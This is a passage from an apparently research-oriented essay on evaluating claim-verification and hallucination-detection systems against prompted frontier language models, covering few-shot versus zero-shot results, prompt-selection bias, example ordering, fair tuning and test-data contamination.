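| GPT-4o, accuracy | 71.3 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 81.7 |

R1 scored higher with every number of examples tested than with none, which contradicts the "consistently" in its developers' remark. The peak at 30 examples may be partly luck, because the scores vary so much. GPT-4o did slightly worse with five or ten examples but much better with more, so anyone who stopped testing at ten would have concluded that examples don't help it.

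The kind of example may matter as much as the task. Huang and Wang gave each review with its label and left the explanation blank, while *From Harm to Help* used long worked solutions. A label alone can convey a convention without steering the model's reasoning. But the nine fact-checking examples included reasoning and o1 still improved with them, so written reasoning isn't always harmful. No study here varies the task and the kind of example separately.

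In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested models on identifying phishing URLs, a task many companies give to a specialised classifier. Half of the 10,000 URLs were phishing attempts. Adding six examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 87.5% to 90.5% for GPT-4o, from 87.6% to 92.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 89.1% to 94.1% for Grok-3-Beta. Claude had gained nothing overall from examples on ClearFacts, so its lack of improvement there does not hold for every task.

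The examples mostly raised Grok's threshold for flagging an address as phishing. Its false alarms fell from about 950 to 250, while the phishing addresses it missed rose from about 130 to 350. The paper describes the drop from 950 to 248 as a fall in missed phishing, but its precision and recall figures show that false alarms fell.

### When examples lower the score

Dwivedi and Soni (2026) also tested news topic classification in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, using 200 articles and four labels. The table gives macro F1 for each number of examples.

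| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

Llama 3.3 70B had gained from examples on ClearFacts, but here two examples lowered its score by 27 points. The design may partly explain the drop, because one to three examples can't cover all four labels, and a model may favour the labels it has seen. The researchers also grouped the examples by label. But with five or eight examples, the model still scored about 12 points below its zero-shot result, so missing labels can't be the whole explanation.

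Results are similarly mixed on hallucination detection, a real verification task. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025; not the team behind ClearFacts) added "not" to statements from three existing datasets, which reversed each statement's correct label. They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the original and negated statements, with zero, two or four examples.

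Four examples raised 13 of the 24 scores, lowered 10 and left one unchanged. The largest gain again came from format. On the original statements from one dataset, Llama 3 8B went from 2% accuracy to 73%, because without examples it had rarely followed the instructions for how to answer. On the negated statements from the same dataset, four examples did not teach the models to handle negation, and all four scored between 43% and 51%, no better than guessing. However, results from models of this size are weak evidence about frontier models.

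### Models released in 2026

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) provides the broadest evidence on recent frontier models. It proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how well the three agree. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%, with enough statistical confidence. A model does better when it agrees with the annotators' shared judgement, so examples that convey a labelling convention ought to help.

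The table shows how many datasets each of the five newest general models passed.

| Model | Datasets tested | Passed, zero-shot | Passed, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 13 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 7 | 5 |

The five models passed 48 times in total with each kind of prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained as many passes as the others lost. This is evidence against assuming that examples help, even on tasks that depend on human judgement. But pass counts are a coarse measure, because a model can get several points closer to the annotators without going from failing to passing.

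The datasets cover subjects such as irony, abusive messages and persuasive writing, as well as images and audio. The two closest to verification are about whether one short text follows from another and about the quality of summaries. The pass rates combine all the datasets, so they don't show how examples affected results on those two.

Newer models can still learn from examples when the instructions leave out the rule. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), fruit names stand for places on a hidden map, and the model has to name the place two steps to the right. The prompt asks it only to complete the pattern. With 32 examples and no reasoning, GPT-6.1 Terra exceeded 80% accuracy. The puzzle is very different from fact-checking, but the result shows that recent models don't simply ignore examples.

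*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests GPT-6 Sol, a model from the second half of 2026, on verification. It compares GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, which return a decision instead of text, on 9,852 samples. The decision models matched GPT-6 Sol on some types of hallucination at a small fraction of its cost. However, the study does not compare prompts with and without examples.

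No published study seems to have tested a frontier model from the second half of 2026 on claim verification both with and without examples. The closest is probably the *ToolHACE* test of GPT-5.4-mini, whose prompt included a faulty definition.

Developers' general advice doesn't settle the question either, because it conflicts and some of it concerns models that are no longer current.

### Run both prompts and report both

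Neither the model nor the type of task reliably predicts whether examples will help. Examples helped Llama 3.3 70B on fact-checking but hurt it badly on news topics, and they helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet on phishing but not on fact-checking. Researchers should therefore run every important general model with and without examples, choose between the two prompts on a development set, and report both test scores.

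The prompt that does better on the development set becomes the baseline. If that is the zero-shot prompt, the baseline is no weaker for the comparison, and readers know that the researchers also tried few-shot prompting. Jacovi and colleagues could have shown this for CoverBench by adding a column for the few-shot attempts that failed.

The other score is still useful. Someone with no labelled examples needs to know how well the zero-shot prompt works. A very large gap between the two scores is also a reason to check the raw answers, since it often means that the model used the wrong format or the software misread its answers. Both prompts should use the same instructions and scoring software, and the paper should report how many answers were unusable.

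With a reasoning model, label-only examples are worth trying as well as examples with written reasoning. Without a development set, researchers shouldn't choose between the zero-shot and few-shot prompts. They can report both scores and say that the trained verifier is more accurate only if it beats both. ClearCheck would fail that test against GPT-4o, because it beat only the zero-shot prompt.

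## Choosing the prompt and the examples

A frontier model's score depends on how researchers word the instructions, whether they include examples, which ones they pick and how they order them. If they try several versions and report the one with the highest test score, they have used the test labels to build the baseline. The baseline's score is then probably too high, which makes a specialised verifier that wasn't selected this way look worse by comparison than it should.

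### Few-shot results that relied on many labels

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that many early results described as few-shot had relied on large sets of held-out labels to pick the prompt. The GPT-3 researchers, for example, had compared phrasings and numbers of examples on validation data. The developers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had tuned its "zero-shot" prompts on 1.28 million labelled images.

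Perez and colleagues tested how well one can choose a prompt using only the few examples that go into it. They tried two standard methods:

- **Cross-validation.** With five examples, the model sees four and predicts the label of the fifth. This is repeated until each example has been left out once. The winning prompt is the one with which the model gives the correct labels the highest probability.
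- **Minimum description length.** The model predicts each example's label after seeing only the earlier ones, so it predicts the third from the first two. This favours prompts that let the model predict well from very little.

"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested two methods of choosing a prompt from a few labelled examples, cross-validation and minimum description length. It used nine models, up to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about 12 candidate prompts. Both methods recovered only 20–40% of the accuracy gap between an average prompt and the best one, leaving them 5 to 7 points below the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random picking. For the smaller models, having up to 40 examples didn't clearly help.

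The results were no more reliable on CommitmentBank, which is closer to claim verification because it tests entailment. On this dataset, cross-validation had a 20% chance of choosing a prompt for GPT-3 that scored about 15 points below average.

The 5 to 7 points may be somewhat exaggerated. Perez and colleagues identified the "best" prompt by its accuracy on the test items, apparently about 120 for each kind of question, so some of those prompts probably scored highest by luck. But the chosen prompts barely beat random ones, and luck in the test set doesn't explain that. Nine exemplars are too few to show which prompt is good, so choosing well requires a separate development set.

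### The best of ten equal prompts

Suppose a researcher writes ten prompts that are all equally good. With each of them, the model would be right about 85% of claims in the long run. The researcher scores all ten on 100 labelled claims. The standard deviation of each score, its typical distance from 85%, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} = 0.036$$

or 3.6 points. The highest of ten independent scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner looks about 5.5 points too good. The researcher reports 90.5% for a prompt whose real accuracy is 85%. A trained verifier with a real accuracy of 88% would seem to lose by 2.5 points, when it is actually three points ahead.

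Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it differs from ordinary overfitting because the weights never change and the model can't have learned the labels. The bias comes entirely from using the same labels to pick the prompt and to report its score.

In practice, some prompts really are better than others, which reduces the bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that covers this case. When the selection data have no other bias, the winner's score is too high by

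$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $\kappa$ is 1.54 for ten candidates, and $h^2$ is the share of the variation that comes from real differences. In the example above, $h^2$ is zero. If real differences and chance contributed equally, $\sigma$ would rise to 5.0 points and the winner would look 3.9 points too good. It would also really be 3.9 points better than the average prompt. Choosing a prompt by its score is therefore worthwhile, as long as the reported score comes from other data.

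### Why shared test items shrink the bias

The figure of 5.5 points assumes that the ten prompts make independent errors, which is unrealistic because all ten use the same model and the same 100 claims. If those claims happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together and no prompt gains an advantage. A prompt can beat the others by luck only on claims that some prompts get right and others get wrong.

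If two prompts were each 85% accurate and made errors independently, one would be right and the other wrong on 25.5% of the claims. If the ten prompts differ from one another in this way on only 10% of the claims, the measured accuracy of the top-scoring prompt is about 3.4 points too high, and if they differ on 5%, it is about 2.4 points too high.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) studied this effect in 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Because of this similarity, researchers could test about four times as many models on the same images with the same guarantee against a misleading score. Ten prompts for one model probably produce more similar errors than 66 different classifiers do, unless one prompt disrupts the format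 of the answers.

When a researcher reads the errors on the test set and rewrites the prompt to fix them, the theoretical worst-case bias grows much faster with the number of attempts than it does for prompts written in advance. Mania and colleagues note that replications of popular image benchmarks found little of this bias. But the main benchmark in their study has 50,000 test images, while many fact-checking datasets contribute only about 100 items to a test.

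Testing prompts on more items makes the winner's score much less inflated. On the 1,590 items in ClearFacts, picking the best of ten equally good prompts that differ on 10% of items would overstate the score by only about 0.9 points. By coincidence, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of public leaderboards, also estimates that one score is inflated by 0.9 points and lowers it to 78.3%. The trained models in *MiniCheck*, *FactCG* and *HalluGuard* were within 0.2 to 1.3 points of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so a lucky prompt could reverse any of those rankings.

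### Order and label balance in GPT-3

Early models were very sensitive to the examples in a prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to classify others. Changing only the order of the four examples raised its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

They traced much of this to two biases, one towards the label that was more common in the prompt and one towards labels near its end. When the prompt had three positive examples followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative.

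These habits mostly shifted the model's threshold and left intact its ability to tell good reviews from bad ones. With one prompt, the model favoured "positive" so strongly that it labelled many negative reviews positive at the usual 50% cut-off. At a cut-off of 68%, it would have been right 94% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also found a correction that needs no labels. They asked the model to classify a meaningless input such as "N/A", measured the bias in its answer, and adjusted its probabilities to cancel that bias. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

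An order of examples that works well for one model may work badly for another. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% with one about half that size. The rankings of the orders for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. Tuning a prompt on one model and reusing it for the others in a results table therefore favours the first model.

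Model size helped more on some tasks than on others. When the examples and their order varied, the largest GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on film reviews, but 2.8 and 5.1 points on two entailment datasets.

### Measurements on newer models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of example choice and example order separately in 15 models. They drew ten sets of examples for each task, put each set in ten different orders and scored every prompt on 500 test items. On average, changing the order gave a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples gave 2.3. Both are much smaller than the swings reported in 2021, but large enough to decide a close comparison.

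Some cases were less stable than the average. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across orders when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, but only 0.9 when sorting news stories by location. Li and colleagues didn't test the full GPT-5 or any Claude model.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a development set can identify a good order. For each set of examples, they scored 128 random orders on up to 1,000 development items, and found that about 250 items were enough. They report that on classification tasks, choosing among 16 to 32 orders recovers over 98% of the best order's accuracy. That figure overstates the benefit, because an average order already achieves most of that accuracy. With Qwen2.5 7B on news topics, the average order scored 62.5%, the chosen one 64.7% and the best one 66.5%, so choosing by development score achieved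 about half of the possible gain. With Gemma 7B on the encyclopedia entries, the chosen order did slightly worse than average. The "best" orders were also picked using test labels, so part of those orders' advantage is luck.

Example orders that worked well on one set of mathematics problems were no better than average on another. This limits how much researchers can gain by tuning the order of one fixed set of examples for a benchmark that combines 14 datasets.

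The effect of example order also depends on the type of task. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reports that reordering the examples changed at most 0.5% of Gemini Pro's and Flash's results on grade-school mathematics, but 32–54% on programming tasks. It suggests that some of the changes in the programs may be harmless, because many different programs can be equally good, while a mathematics problem has one right answer. Verdicts on claims probably fall between these extremes, since reordering should not change the verdict on a clear claim but could change it on a borderline one.

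### Prompts for classifying text messages

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, *PLOS One*, August 2026), an economics study, is the most thorough recent test of prompt wording. It used the instructions written for human annotators in three experiments as prompts. One experiment's task is to decide whether a player's message contains a promise. The other two tasks are to judge how many steps ahead a player is thinking, in a voting game and in coordination games.

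The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy when prompted with either a one-line definition of the categories or the full instructions, each with and without the annotators' worked examples. There were 21 examples for promises, 13 for the voting game and 5 for the coordination games.

| Task | One line | Full instructions | One line and examples | Full instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2 | 74.2 | 89.8 | 88.2 |
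| Voting game | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| Coordination games | 49.6 | 81.0 | 70.0 | 81.7 |

The study tested all four combinations of brief or full instructions, with and without examples, on a current model. In both games, the benefits of examples and instructions largely overlapped, as they seem to in fact-checking. For promises, the full instructions added almost nothing, but the examples added 14 points or more. Language models can already recognise a promise without detailed instructions, but the examples presumably showed how these annotators treated unclear messages.

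Wording and layout hardly mattered compared with these gains. Çelebi and Penczynski tried four alternatives to their standard layout on each of the three tasks with four models. With the full instructions in the prompt, only 2 of the 48 comparisons showed a significant change, one better and one worse. Without examples, paraphrasing the instructions changed accuracy by less than one point. Results were less stable with shorter prompts and smaller models. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that earlier reports of fragile prompts came mostly from weak models or from prompts that left out necessary information.

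This is good evidence against spending days polishing a prompt's wording, but two features of the study limit how far it applies to verifiers. Çelebi and Penczynski took their examples from the annotators' instructions, so they measured how much examples help but not how much the choice of examples matters. They also kept only messages on which two annotators agreed, which removed many of the borderline cases that a small change to the prompt could affect.

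### Five sets of examples for fact-checking

Seo and colleagues ran the most relevant test for claim verification. They made four more sets of nine examples in the same way as the first, tried them on four of their models, and measured macro F1 on ClearFacts.

| Model | Zero-shot | Main set | Four extra sets | Average of extra sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 to 87.4 | 87.0 |
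| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3 to 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5 to 84.7 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4 to 75.1 | 74.4 |

The choice of example set made little difference compared with the gain over the zero-shot prompt. GPT-4o's scores with the extra sets span one point, and the lowest is 3.1 points above its zero-shot score. Llama 3.1 8B's scores vary more, by 1.7 points, but its smallest gain is 6.2 points.

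The main set wasn't unusually favourable either. Gemini scored highest with it out of the five sets, but Llama did better with three of the others. Averaged over the four models, scores with the main set are only about 0.1 points higher than with the extra sets.

The spread is also smaller than the uncertainty from the limited number of test items. For a score near 87 on 1,590 items, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, so a different sample of claims could change GPT-4o's score more than a different set of examples did. This margin doesn't apply directly to the gain from examples, because both prompts were run on the same claims. By the earlier estimate, the standard error of a difference between two prompts on ClearFacts is about 0.8 points, so a gain of nearly four points is very unlikely to be chance.

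Some of the variation between sets may come from rerunning the model. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8–12% of classifications changed at least once when researchers repeated an identical prompt 30 to 50 times. If two runs of the same prompt differed in correctness on 3% of the claims in ClearFacts, that alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 0.3 points. GPT-4o's scores with its four extra sets have a standard deviation of 0.36 points.

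GPT-4o and Qwen score higher than MiniCheck 7B, which scored 81.2, with every set of examples. GPT-4o's lowest few-shot score is 5.2 points higher, and Qwen's is 2.3 points higher. Llama 3.1 8B scores well below MiniCheck 7B with every set.

But all five sets included written reasoning in every example and had twice as many "unsupported" examples as "supported" ones. The test shows that this design works reliably with different examples. It gives little evidence of how the models would score with equal numbers of supported and unsupported examples, with labels alone, or with four examples instead of nine.

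Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) used a different recipe for *FACTEVAL*, a test of how small changes to a claim affect verifiers. They picked two random examples per label from the dataset they were testing. Such examples reflect that dataset's label convention more closely, so they might raise the score more, but they also raise the risk of leaking test data into the prompt. Comparing recipes would require the same code as the test by Seo and colleagues, and would be more useful than testing a sixth set made in the same way as the other five.

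### Tuning both sides equally

If researchers use labels from a dataset's development split to choose the frontier model's prompt, they should let the trained verifier use them too, most simply to set its cut-off between "unsupported" and "supported". In *FactCG*, only the trained model had the advantage of using these labels. Choosing GPT-4o's prompt separately for each dataset while holding the verifier to a single cut-off would instead be unfair to the verifier.

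Perez and colleagues propose a strict rule for such comparisons, which is to count every label that influenced any decision about a method, including the wording of its prompt, as data the method used. Under this rule, a prompt with nine examples chosen on 250 development items has used 259 labels. They add that someone with that many labels might do better to train on them. A fair test should therefore also train the verifier further on the development items if that helps, with some of them held back to choose the settings.

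They also show how much tuning can inflate a trained model's score. ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning on 32 labelled examples, averaged 77.2 on a group of language tasks when they picked its settings by validation score. When they used only the 32 examples to pick the settings, it averaged about 73, below the 74.1 and 76.8 of the two older methods it was meant to improve on.

Two methods can have access to the same labels but get different numbers of attempts. The effect of luck also depends on what is being tried. A verifier's cut-off is a single number, and moving it slightly changes only a few verdicts, so the candidate cut-offs perform similarly and the best one's score can owe little to luck. Ten prompts with different examples can differ much more, so the best prompt's score can owe more to luck. The number of attempts also doesn't show whether they addressed the right problem. In the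 mental-health study, for instance, the prompted model still had a poor cut-off after 50 rounds of automatic optimisation.

The two fair comparisons suggested earlier for *MiniCheck* also apply more generally. In one, no system uses labels from the test datasets, so the results are useful to a buyer who has a new task and no labels. The other lets every system use the same development set in whatever way suits it, which makes the results useful to a buyer who can label a few hundred items. Researchers can report both with little extra work.

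### A procedure for choosing the prompt

When every system may use the development set, the following steps would prevent most of the problems described above:

1. Fix a pool of perhaps 60 labelled examples before scoring anything, and record where they came from. No item in the pool should appear in the development or test set.
2. Draw five random sets of examples from the pool with the same mix of labels, and put each in two random orders. Together with a zero-shot prompt that has the same instructions, this gives 11 candidates.
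3. Score all 11 on a development set of at least 250 items and choose the best, separately for each important model.
4. Set the trained verifier's cut-off and other options on the same development set.
5. Run the chosen prompt on the test set and report that score as the baseline, whatever it turns out to be.
6. Run the other prompts on the test set too, and report the mean and range of the ten few-shot scores.
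7. Compare the chosen prompt with the verifier claim by claim.

The development score in step 3 should never be the headline result, because choosing the highest-scoring prompt inflates it. With 250 items and ten equally good prompts, any two of which differ on a tenth of the items, the highest score would be about 2.2 points too high on average.

The scores in steps 5 and 6 measure different things. The chosen prompt's test score estimates what someone can achieve with a development set, while the mean of the ten scores estimates what someone would get by writing a reasonable few-shot prompt and using it without checking it. If another prompt scores higher on the test set than the chosen one, the researchers should include its score in the range but not switch to that prompt.

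Step 7 matters because both systems judge the same claims. Suppose that the frontier model and the verifier are both right on 1,250 of 1,590 claims and both wrong on 70. On 160 claims only the frontier model is right, and on 110 only the verifier is. The frontier model leads by 50 claims, or 3.1 points. McNemar's test, which Çelebi and Penczynski use throughout, ignores the claims on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and asks whether the rest could be split this unevenly by chance:

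$$z = \frac{160 - 110}{\sqrt{160 + 110}} = 3.0$$

A value above 2 is unusual if the systems are equally accurate, so this lead is probably real. With 145 and 125 instead of 160 and 110, the lead would be 1.3 points and $z$ would be 1.2, which is weak evidence of a difference.

McNemar's test applies to plain accuracy. For macro F1 or balanced accuracy, researchers can use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test claims with replacement and recalculates the gap between the two systems each time. The result is often inconclusive on small test sets. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), for example, a prompt with three examples covered only half of the six labels, so the study also tested a prompt with one example for each label. The difference between the two prompts was not statistically significant in a paired bootstrap.

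Some projects have too few labels for separate development and test sets. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose splitting the available items many times. In each split, one part is used to set the weight of each prompt and the other to measure the result. The final score is the average over all splits. In their experiments with 11 open models, reporting scores this way sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

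However, their standard weighting gives better prompts only slightly more weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, two prompts that score 0.9 and 0.8 get weights of about 52% and 48%, so the reported figure is close to the plain average of the candidates. To measure how well the chosen prompt performs, researchers need a sharper weighting or can pick the best prompt in each split, although the paper's statistical guarantees don't fully cover the second option.

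The full procedure is affordable, at about $81. It takes 4,340 calls to score 11 prompts on 250 development items and the chosen prompt on 1,590 test items. The price assumes $18.75 per thousand checks, the earlier rough estimate for GPT-5.2 with nine examples. Running the other ten prompts on the test set would add about $300. Running them on a random subset of the test items would cost less but give a rougher range.

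## Keeping test data out of prompts and training

A model can judge a claim correctly because it has already seen the answer. When researchers compare a specialised verifier with a frontier model, this contamination can favour either one, so it matters where the test data leaked as well as whether it did.

### Who benefits from each kind of leak

| Leak | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| An exemplar repeats a test item | The prompted model |
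| An exemplar comes from the test dataset's own training split | The prompted model, unless the verifier was trained on that split |
| A frontier model read a public benchmark during pretraining | The frontier model, and perhaps the verifier's base model |
| A verifier was trained on documents that the test also uses | The verifier |

A few repeated test items in a fixed prompt do little damage if the test set is large. If all nine exemplars in a prompt were copies of ClearFacts items, they could add at most nine correct answers out of 1,590, or 0.6 points. In a dataset of 90 items, they could add ten points. The risk is also much greater when software picks new exemplars for each test item by similarity, as in Mishra and colleagues' work on political texts, because the search will probably find any near-copy of the test item in the pool. Benchmarks do contain copies. Seo and colleagues,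 for example, removed three that came from CoverBench.

Taking few-shot examples from the test dataset's training split shows the model how the data is labelled without revealing any test answers. The comparison is fair as long as the verifier may use that split too.

A verifier can also learn shortcuts from a full training split. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Hover dataset, reports that a small model trained on claims without any evidence was right on 63.7% of the development claims. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the claims were supported and half were not. With the right evidence, a similar model reached 81.2%. A verifier fine-tuned on Hover's 18,171 training claims could learn the same clues in the wording, but a prompted model could hardly learn them from nine exemplars.

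Pretraining is the hardest source of test-data leakage to check because outsiders can't search a closed model's training data. Leakage can help specialised verifiers as well as frontier models. ClearCheck started as Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining data may well include the same public benchmarks, though a larger model has probably memorised more of them.

### Where the nine exemplars came from

Seo and colleagues drew their exemplars at random from the third round of ANLI and from their own synthetic claims that need several steps of reasoning. They state that both sources are "completely decontaminated with the test set", but describe no check for this. The only overlap search they describe compared each test claim with its own document to remove copied claims, so it couldn't find test items among the exemplars.

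The statement is probably true of the exemplars if it means that none of them repeats a test item. ANLI isn't one of the 14 test datasets, and the researchers generated the synthetic claims with a language model. The code release includes the exemplars, nine short texts that readers can compare with the test set.

It is less clear whether the statement also covers shared source documents. This matters little for nine exemplars but more for training data, because the same two sources supplied all 82,200 of ClearCheck's training items and ANLI supplied some of MiniCheck's.

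### Wikipedia passages in ANLI and Hover

ANLI and Hover both draw on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, which was collected in three rounds of people reading a short passage and writing a statement designed to fool a model. The passages for the first two rounds came from HotpotQA's training set or from a Wikipedia search using HotpotQA questions. The third round added news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to articles, and only about a fifth of its training items use Wikipedia.

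The exemplars therefore carry little risk of overlap, because their ANLI items came from the third round. The verifiers' training data may overlap more. The first two rounds supply 62,406 of ANLI's 162,865 training items, or 38%. If ClearCheck's 57,000 ANLI items had the same mix, about 22,000 of them would use passages found through HotpotQA.

Jiang and colleagues built Hover by having people rewrite HotpotQA questions and answers as claims. They used about 12,000 questions, 5,000 from the training set and the rest from the development set. They then made some claims harder by replacing a name with a description from another Wikipedia article.

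A rough calculation suggests that few Hover claims share a HotpotQA question with ANLI. HotpotQA has about 90,000 training questions, and ANLI's first two rounds use 4,774 passages. If each passage came from a different random question, ANLI would have used about 5% of the training questions, including about 265 of the 5,000 that Hover uses. Those 265 are about 2% of all the questions Hover uses, so we would expect six or seven of the 300 Hover claims that Seo and colleagues sampled to share a question with ANLI. The number of shared articles could be much higher, because well-known articles appear under many questions.

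Even if ANLI and Hover share a passage, the passage doesn't reveal the label, because the ANLI statement about it is different from the Hover claim. The verifier receives the evidence at test time anyway, so at most it would process that passage somewhat better.

The scores show no sign of a large benefit from shared passages either. The 8B model trained on ANLI alone scored 75.6 on Hover, below all four few-shot models in the same table, which scored from 78.3 to 85.3. It scored 80.8 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets and beat one of the four. MiniCheck shows the same pattern. If shared passages had helped much, these verifiers should have done relatively well on Hover.

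ClearCheck's synthetic data also came from Wikipedia, but adding it helped more on CoverBench than on Hover, even though much of CoverBench is financial, legal or medical material. The gain on Hover therefore looks more like better reasoning than familiarity with particular articles, although some of CoverBench's tables may also come from Wikipedia.

The shared source hardly affects the prompted models beyond what pretraining had already done. A frontier model was almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, and one more passage in the prompt won't help it judge 300 unrelated claims.

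### WiCE claims in MiniCheck's training data

*MiniCheck* has a more direct overlap between its training and test sources. The paper cites WiCE, one of the test datasets in LLM-AggreFact, as a source of the Wikipedia claims used to build its claim-to-document training items. It doesn't specify which part of WiCE the claims came from, so some test claims might have entered the training data.

The damage is limited because the training data pairs the same claim with both labels, so a verifier that had memorised a WiCE claim would still need the test document to label it.

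In another experiment in the same paper, MiniCheck-FT5's score on WiCE rose from 72.2 to 75.5 when it was trained without the claim-to-document items, while its average over all ten datasets fell by two points. WiCE has only 358 test items, so the rise could be chance. But if leaked claims had helped, removing them should have lowered the WiCE score.

The document-to-claim items carry less risk because they come from news articles that the researchers collected from November 2023 onwards. The news summaries in LLM-AggreFact are based on much older article collections, so the two sets can't share an article, though a new article may repeat old facts.

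### Related dialogues in *ToolHACE*

Copies are a bigger danger when researchers create many items from one source. Ivanov and colleagues started with 11,300 dialogues between users and chatbots that call tools. They often kept the correct answer from a dialogue and made one or more flawed versions of it. If they had split these items at random, the correct version could have been in the training set and a flawed version in the test set.

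The effect would depend on the type of error. Suppose the training set contains a correct answer about the weather, and the test set contains the same answer with an added offer to do something the available tools can't do. A detector that remembered the original could spot the extra sentence without checking the tools. For some contradictions, however, the researchers changed the tool's output and left the answer alone. A detector that remembered the answer as correct would be more likely to miss these errors.

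To prevent both, the researchers removed every training item whose dialogue also appeared in the test set. The dialogue is the right unit to split on, because an exact-match search would have missed most of the edited versions. *MiniCheck* similarly kept all the answers to a question in the same split when it divided four of its datasets.

Splitting by dialogue can't remove patterns that appear throughout the dataset. For example, 99.0% of the impossible offers originally began with "Would you like", probably because the only example in the prompt the researchers used to generate these answers has an offer that starts with those words. Even with no test items in the training set, a detector could learn the phrase from thousands of training answers and ignore the tools completely.

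After fixing the offers, the researchers also had to make sure that the type of error could not be guessed from an answer's length. They made "twins" that kept the answer word for word but changed the context, so the label could not be inferred from the answer alone. If an answer contained an unsupported fact, for example, they added that fact to the tool's output and labelled the twin correct.

The prompted models also received some information about how the errors were made. Their instructions include the hint that the wrong part of an answer with an unsolicited offer is almost always at the end. Zero-shot GPT-4o scored 77.5 at marking the wrong words in impossible offers, only four points below the fine-tuned 2B model, compared with gaps of about 15 points on unsupported additions and 21 on contradictions. A whole sentence at the end may be easy to mark even without the hint, but the hint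 may also have helped.

Other habits may remain, because the same models and methods produced errors for both the training and test sets. *Adversarial NLI* gives some idea of how much this can matter. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set so that no model could learn those writers' habits in training. The table compares accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on these writers' statements.

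| Model | Whole test set | Writers unseen in training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, not trained on ANLI | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| BERT, trained on all three rounds | 50.5 | 46.3 |
| RoBERTa, not trained on ANLI | 31.1 | 31.4 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ANLI and other data | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Before training on ANLI, the models did equally well on both groups of statements. After training, they scored about four points lower on statements by unseen writers than on the others. Part of their improvement therefore probably came from learning how particular people write, an advantage a prompted model doesn't have. If *ToolHACE* has a similar effect, that effect would explain only a small part of the fine-tuned detector's roughly 30-point lead in detecting errors.

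One check would be to score the detector separately on the natural mistakes from small models, which nobody inserted. Another would be to test it on new errors generated by a model that was not used to make the training set.

### Methods for finding leaks

Researchers have the exemplars, the fine-tuning data and the test set, so they can search all three for overlap. The standard method is to store every run of n consecutive words (an n-gram) in the training text, then check whether any run from the test items matches. The GPT-3 paper used 13-word runs to find test items that might have leaked, and compared the model's scores with and without them.

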